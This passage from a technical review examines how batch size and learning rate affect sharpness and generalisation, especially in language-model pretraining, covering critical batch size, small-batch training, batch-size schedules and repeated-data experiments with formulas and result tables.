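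Some interventions do support the flatness explanation. Mason-Williams and colleagues cite work by Han and colleagues (2025) on grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and generalises much later. Preventing relative flatness from improving during training made it harder for the network to leave the memorisation phase. As with SAM, the intervention could have affected more than sharpness.

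Training penalties have two further limitations as evidence. Cheng and colleagues point out that penalising a quantity can help even if that quantity does not explain generalisation. For instance, weight decay often helps, although rescaling can change the length of the weight vector without changing the function. Jiang and colleagues add that a quantity may still be a cause of good generalisation even if penalising it fails to help, because SGD may already be controlling it.

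### Separating the ratio, sharpness and accuracy

Experiments that vary the learning rate η and batch size B support the claim that these settings affect both sharpness and test accuracy. The rescaling argument refutes the claim that low raw curvature makes the final network generalise better. Two weaker claims could still be true: that sharpness during training influences which function the network learns, and that flatness over larger distances reflects something useful about that function.

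To test the first, researchers could train copies of one network with the same initial weights, data order, learning rate and batch size, and add a term to the loss that pushes adaptive sharpness towards a different value in each copy. They would stop every run at the same training loss and compare test accuracies. In a second experiment, they would vary η/B and adjust the added term so that sharpness followed the same path in every run. If η/B affects accuracy through sharpness, accuracy should change in the first experiment and stay constant in the second. If η/B affects accuracy in some other way, accuracy should still change in the second.

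The added term could have side effects, as SAM does, so the experiment would need at least two different methods of reaching the same sharpness. If the methods gave different accuracies, sharpness alone could not explain the result. Repeating the measurements with large changes to the weights would test the second claim, since a method can lower local curvature without making the wider region around the minimum less steep.

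## Whether the gap appears in language-model pretraining

Most of the experiments so far trained image classifiers on the same pictures dozens or hundreds of times. Language-model pretraining, in which a transformer learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, usually makes a single pass through its data. The evidence that small batches improve the final model is weak for single-pass training and much stronger when training repeats the same text.

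### Why a single pass is different

With repeated data, a network can lower its training loss by memorising details that hold only for its training examples. In a single pass, every batch is a new sample from the same source, so the loss on a batch, measured before the update, is an unbiased estimate of the loss on new text. Memorising a document lowers this loss only if the same details appear in other documents. There is therefore no fixed training set that gradient noise could keep the model from memorising. Noise could still matter because the loss has many minima, and noise might lead training to a better one.

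### Fresh data against repeated data

In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) trained the same networks both in a single pass over fresh data and on a smaller fixed set. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-5m, a synthetic version of CIFAR-10 with five million images, and on 50,000 of those images. They trained GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on fresh web text and on a fixed subset of about 100 million tokens. For ImageNet, they approximated a single pass with ten epochs of altered images. They compared batch sizes after equal numbers of updates.

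When training data was repeated, large batches had a lower test loss than small ones at first but levelled off at a higher loss. Their loss stayed lower throughout training on fresh data.

However, comparing runs after the same number of updates does not isolate the effect of the noise, because runs with larger batches also process more examples. With fresh data, this means training on more text, which helps, while with repeated data it means more passes over the same examples, which can cause overfitting. When Vyas and colleagues plotted the ResNet-18 results against the number of examples instead of updates, large batches did worse in both settings.

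Their second experiment is better evidence. They trained GPT-2-small with batches of 64 for 2,880 steps, then switched to 512 without changing the learning rate. The loss dropped quickly and then followed the curve of a run that had used 512 from the start, shifted in time. This should not have happened if the earlier noise had led the model to a different kind of solution. After a similar switch, a ResNet-18 differed in its predictions from a large-batch network at the same loss by about as much as two large-batch networks with different random seeds differed from each other. Vyas and colleagues conclude that, with fresh data, noise slows training but does not change the path it follows.

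They also prove that when the loss is quadratic, noise can only raise its expected value. This adds little, because a quadratic loss has no second minimum that noise could move the parameters to. The empirical result could have been different, though. In one of their single-pass runs, a small amount of weight decay lowered the test loss, so regularisers can help even without repeated data.

*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports a later comparison in which the learning rate was tuned separately for each batch size and a language model was trained on 10.4 billion tokens at every setting. The lowest loss differed by only 0.001 between batches of 256,000 and one million tokens, and a batch of two million came within 0.004. Over this eightfold range, changes in the noise and the number of updates had little effect on the loss.

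### The critical batch size

Work on pretraining therefore mostly asks how large a batch can be before it wastes data. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, started from a single step. If g is the full gradient, an SGD step changes the loss on average by about

−η‖g‖² + ½η²(gᵀHg + Tr(HC)/B).

With the best learning rate for each batch size, the loss falls by

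(largest possible fall) / (1 + B_noise/B), where B_noise = Tr(HC) / (gᵀHg).

B_noise is the gradient noise scale. Despite its name it is a number of examples, unlike the noise scale ηN/B of Smith and Le. If the curvature is the same in every direction, H cancels and the formula becomes

B_simple = Tr(C) / ‖g‖².

For example, if Tr(C) = 10 and ‖g‖² = 0.01, the noise scale is 1,000. One step with a batch of 100 then achieves 9% of the largest possible fall in loss, compared with 50% for a batch of 1,000 and 91% for a batch of 10,000. The first tenfold increase in batch size multiplies the fall in loss per step by 5.5, but the second multiplies it by only 1.8.

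For a whole run, let S be the number of steps and E the number of examples needed to reach some loss, with S_min and E_min the smallest possible values of each. McCandlish and colleagues derive

(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1,

and define the critical batch size as E_min/S_min. It should be close to the noise scale, averaged over training. The table uses S_min = 10,000 and E_min = 10 million, which give a critical batch size of 1,000.

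| B | Steps | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110,000 | 11 million |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 20 million |
| 10,000 | 11,000 | 110 million |

This is a smooth version of the pattern that Shallue and colleagues measured, in which increasing the batch size at first reduces the number of training steps almost proportionally and eventually has little effect. It describes the speed of optimisation, not generalisation. The noise scale also grows during training, because the full gradient shrinks as the loss falls while the differences between examples' gradients remain. On tasks ranging from digit recognition to the game Dota 2, the noise scale predicted the largest useful batch size to within about an order of magnitude.

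### Direct measurements on OLMo

Language models rarely meet the assumptions behind B_simple, because they are trained with Adam and their curvature differs greatly between directions. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, therefore measured the critical batch size directly on OLMo, a family of open language models. Starting from a saved checkpoint, they trained several copies with different batch sizes for two billion tokens each, scaling the learning rate by the square-root rule for Adam. They defined the critical batch size as the largest one reached before the loss rose more than 0.01 above that of a smaller batch.

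For models with one billion and seven billion parameters, the critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 sequences, or 17 million tokens. B_simple underestimated the critical batch size by several orders of magnitude, and for the larger model it did not follow the same trend.

If the critical batch size grows during training, a run can start with small batches and enlarge them later. Merrill and colleagues tested this batch-size warmup on the smaller model, doubling the batch size after 168 billion and 503 billion tokens. They stopped pretraining at 608 billion tokens, then trained on another 50 billion while reducing the learning rate to zero.

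| Batch size in sequences | Loss before the final decay | Loss after it | Updates saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 throughout | 2.6057 | 2.5486 | – |
| 1,024, then 2,048, then 4,096 | 2.5891 | 2.5433 | 43% |
| 4,096 throughout | 2.5962 | 2.5506 | 75% |

Batch-size warmup gave the lowest loss, with 43% fewer updates than the small batch. But after the final decay, all three losses were within 0.0073 of one another, which is less than the 0.01 tolerance Merrill and colleagues used when they measured the critical batch size. By that standard, the run that used a batch size of 4,096 throughout did just as well and saved far more updates. The small batch's disadvantage also shrank from 0.017 to 0.005 as the learning rate fell, which suggests that much of it came from noise that had kept the weights from settling.

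The small-batch run did score best on a set of question-answering tasks, both before and after the decay. This could reflect a benefit that the training loss does not measure, but with only one run of each schedule it could equally be chance.

### Batches of a single sequence

In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-million-parameter model on 600 million tokens, using batches of 1 to 4,096 sequences. They searched over the learning rate and averaging coefficients for SGD, Adam, Muon and Adafactor, a variant of Adam that needs less memory. Training was stable even at B = 1, although practitioners often avoid very small batches because they expect instability. Every optimiser did best at the smallest batch size, and the differences between optimisers grew with batch size.

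Training with small batches was also much less sensitive to hyperparameters. With Adam, B = 1 gave nearly the best loss over the whole range of values tested, while larger batches did much worse when a hyperparameter was set wrong. Adam's running average of squared gradients did have to be adjusted to cover the same number of tokens at every batch size, so a coefficient of 0.95 at B = 512 becomes 0.9999 at B = 1. This adjustment is also part of the scaling rule of Malladi and colleagues. An earlier study had found that batches of 16 and 32 did worse than batches of 128 and 256, but the difference disappeared when Marek and colleagues repeated its experiment with the adjustment.

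Small batches have an advantage in optimisation. All the runs saw the same amount of text, so B = 1 made 4,096 times as many updates as the largest batch. Marek and colleagues suggest that large batches need a better-tuned optimiser because they need large steps, which depend on predicting the loss far from the current weights. They also suggest that language models stop training long before they converge, while the gradient is still strong enough for a small batch to estimate it usefully. None of these explanations involves small batches finding a better minimum. Vyas and colleagues found that large batches did better, but they compared runs after equal numbers of updates rather than equal amounts of text, so the results don't conflict.

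The small-batch advantage mostly disappeared at larger scale. When both learning rates were tuned, Adam at B = 1 merely matched AdamW at B = 512 on GPT-2-small. On a model with 1.3 billion parameters, Adam at B = 1 beat AdamW at B = 512, but the large-batch run used untuned default settings.

Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, found a related pattern on text, images, DNA and molecules. With the number of examples fixed, SGD tended to reach lower training loss at small batch sizes and Adam at large ones. The batch size at which Adam overtook SGD depended on both the data and the network. Comparing batch sizes with only one optimiser can therefore mislead readers about what large batches can do.

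### Increasing the batch during pretraining

Developers of large models increase the batch size during training. According to *LIBRA* (2026), LLaMA 3 went from 4 million to 16 million tokens per batch, MiniMax-01 from 16 million to 128 million, and DeepSeek-V3 from 3,072 to 15,360 sequences. Each developer tuned its schedule by hand.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, give a reason to do this when the learning rate stays constant for most of the run, as is now common. The formula of McCandlish and colleagues implies that a smaller batch always needs fewer examples to reach a given loss. With a constant learning rate, they found that this was true only at first. Later the loss curves crossed, and larger batches needed fewer examples.

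The noisy quadratic model explains the crossing, because a small batch has a higher noise floor and so stops improving at a higher loss. The best batch size therefore increases as the target loss falls. On two Qwen3 models, a batch-size schedule of 2, 4, 5 and 6 million tokens, changing every 125 billion tokens, gave a lower training loss and better benchmark scores than a constant 4 million. Over 500 billion tokens, this schedule also makes about 12% more updates than the constant batch size, which may account for some of the gain. Raising the learning rate along with the batch size did not help, presumably because it restored the noise that the larger batch removed.

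Small batches lead to flatter regions in pretraining, as in image classifiers. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained models of 93 million and 170 million parameters at a fixed learning rate. Sharpness was very high after the first update and then fell steeply, whereas in the edge-of-stability experiments it rose. Later in training, a batch of 0.49 million tokens gave a wider basin than one of 7.8 million. In their theory, more noise makes the basin wider but shallower, and the strength of the noise is proportional to η/B. They recommend small batches for most of the run and larger ones late in training, and report that increasing the batch size at that stage has much the same effect as lowering the learning rate.

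The relation between flatness and the ratio of learning rate to batch size therefore seems to carry over to language models, but the supposed benefit of flatness does not seem to. If a flat basin alone improved performance on new text, ending training with large batches should make that performance worse.

### Repeated text brings the gap back

Single-pass training assumes a plentiful supply of new text. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, note that the stock of public human writing is growing more slowly than the demand for training data, so developers increasingly repeat it. In their experiments, a token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after four or five epochs for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter. They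 did not study batch size.

In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a pool of one billion tokens, using AdamW and sequences of 4,096 tokens. Min tuned the learning rate, weight decay and number of epochs separately for each batch size. The table gives the lowest validation loss at each batch size.

| B (sequences) | Learning rate | Epochs | Updates | Validation loss |
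|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0005 | 20 | 305,000 | 3.017 |
| 32 | 0.0005 | 20 | 153,000 | 3.001 |
| 64 | 0.001 | 20 | 76,000 | 2.977 |
| 128 | 0.001 | 16 | 31,000 | 2.998 |
| 256 | 0.002 | 12 | 11,000 | 3.037 |
| 512 | 0.002 | 8 | 3,800 | 3.124 |

The best batch size was 64 sequences, whereas public models of similar size used 512 to 2,048. Formulas fitted to single-pass training put the best batch size for the same amount of computation at 2.9 to 4.7 times Min's. A batch size of 64 was also best on three separately drawn pools of text, and losses varied far less between pools than between batch sizes. Models with 153 million and 474 million parameters had the same best batch size.

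Too few updates cannot explain the result at B = 512. Its training loss was higher than at B = 64 early on but later fell below it. Its validation loss stayed higher throughout, and rose from 3.124 after 8 epochs to 3.198 after 12. The large batch therefore had a wider gap between training and validation loss, and training for longer, the remedy of Hoffer and colleagues, widened that gap. Smith, Elsen and De had seen a similar decline in performance in a small language model trained with many passes through its data.

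At the other end of the range, training with B = 16 eventually reached a lower training loss than B = 64 but a higher validation loss. Min attributes this to overfitting from the additional updates. Part of the difference may also come from the optimiser, because Min kept Adam's second averaging coefficient at 0.95 for every batch size. Marek and colleagues' rule would raise it to about 0.987 when the batch shrinks from 64 to 16.

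Min suggests that large batches overfit sooner because they have less gradient noise. The tuned learning rates complicate this explanation. For Adam, η/√B determines the noise per epoch as long as noise dominates the gradient, and η/√B varies by a factor of only 1.4 in the table. If the square-root rule held over the whole range, all six runs would have had similar noise and results. The rule may fail at the larger batch sizes, where the gradient is less noisy, but Min did not measure the noise. Min did not measure sharpness either, so the experiment does not test whether flatness matters.

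### Other ways to prevent overfitting

If small batches help by preventing memorisation, their advantage should shrink when other methods also prevent it. Min's experiments with data order show this.

| Training method | Loss, B = 64 | Loss, B = 512 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same batches in the same order every epoch | 3.011 | 3.205 | 0.194 |
| Sequences reshuffled every epoch | 2.977 | 3.124 | 0.147 |
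| Documents repacked into new sequences every epoch | 2.971 | 3.064 | 0.093 |
| Repacking, with shared and decayed embeddings | 2.946 | 3.030 | 0.084 |

The last method uses the same matrix to represent tokens at the input and the output, and applies weight decay to it. Together, the changes removed more than half of the difference between the two batch sizes. For the two smaller models, the best batch size rose from 64 to 128 with the last method. These results agree with what Geiping and colleagues found on images, that explicit regularisation can provide much of the benefit of small batches, although some difference remained in the language models.

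Weight decay interacts with batch size more directly, because AdamW applies it at every update. In its usual form, each update shrinks the weights by the learning rate times the decay setting. Min's choices at the best epoch included a decay setting of 0.3 for both B = 64 and B = 512. With those choices, weight decay alone would shrink the weights by about 68% per epoch at B = 64 but only 25% at B = 512. A comparison that keeps the decay setting fixed therefore regularises large batches less. Min avoided this by tuning the setting at each batch size. The tuning mattered most for large batches, while at B = 64 the value chosen for one epoch was still the best after twenty. Since the search allowed settings up to ten times as high, weak decay is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

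Weight decay also affected how much batch schedules helped in single-pass training. When Zhou, Huang and colleagues lowered it from 0.1 to 0.01, the advantage of their growing-batch schedule nearly disappeared, and both schedules did worse. A result about batch size at one level of weight decay may therefore not hold at another.

The best batch size also depends on how much text is available. Across pools of 0.33, one and three billion tokens, the best batch size and number of epochs both rose with pool size. In Min's fit, the best batch size grows as the 0.36 power of the pool size, which is slower than the proportional growth Smith and Le predicted for SGD at a fixed learning rate. The fit uses only twelve points, and the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and were all dense, using every weight for every token. Min's extrapolation to 70 billion parameters and ten trillion tokens,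 at about 1,536 sequences per batch, is only an illustration.

Small batches also take a long time to train. In about 3,800 updates, a run with B = 64 goes through the one-billion-token pool once and reaches a loss of 3.397, while a run with B = 512 goes through it eight times and reaches 3.124. After about 30,500 updates, B = 64 reaches 3.029, lower than a B = 512 run of any length with the same recipe. Given enough time, a small batch on fewer processors can therefore reach a lower loss than a large batch on more processors.

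Min tried to get the benefit of small batches without the extra time. Adding structured noise to large-batch gradients made training unstable, so those runs do not show whether restoring the noise would have closed the gap. Reducing the batch size during training gave no better trade-off between time and loss. Min also tried DiLoCo, in which groups of processors make 32 separate updates before combining their results. It did not consistently lower the validation loss, though it raised accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to passages.
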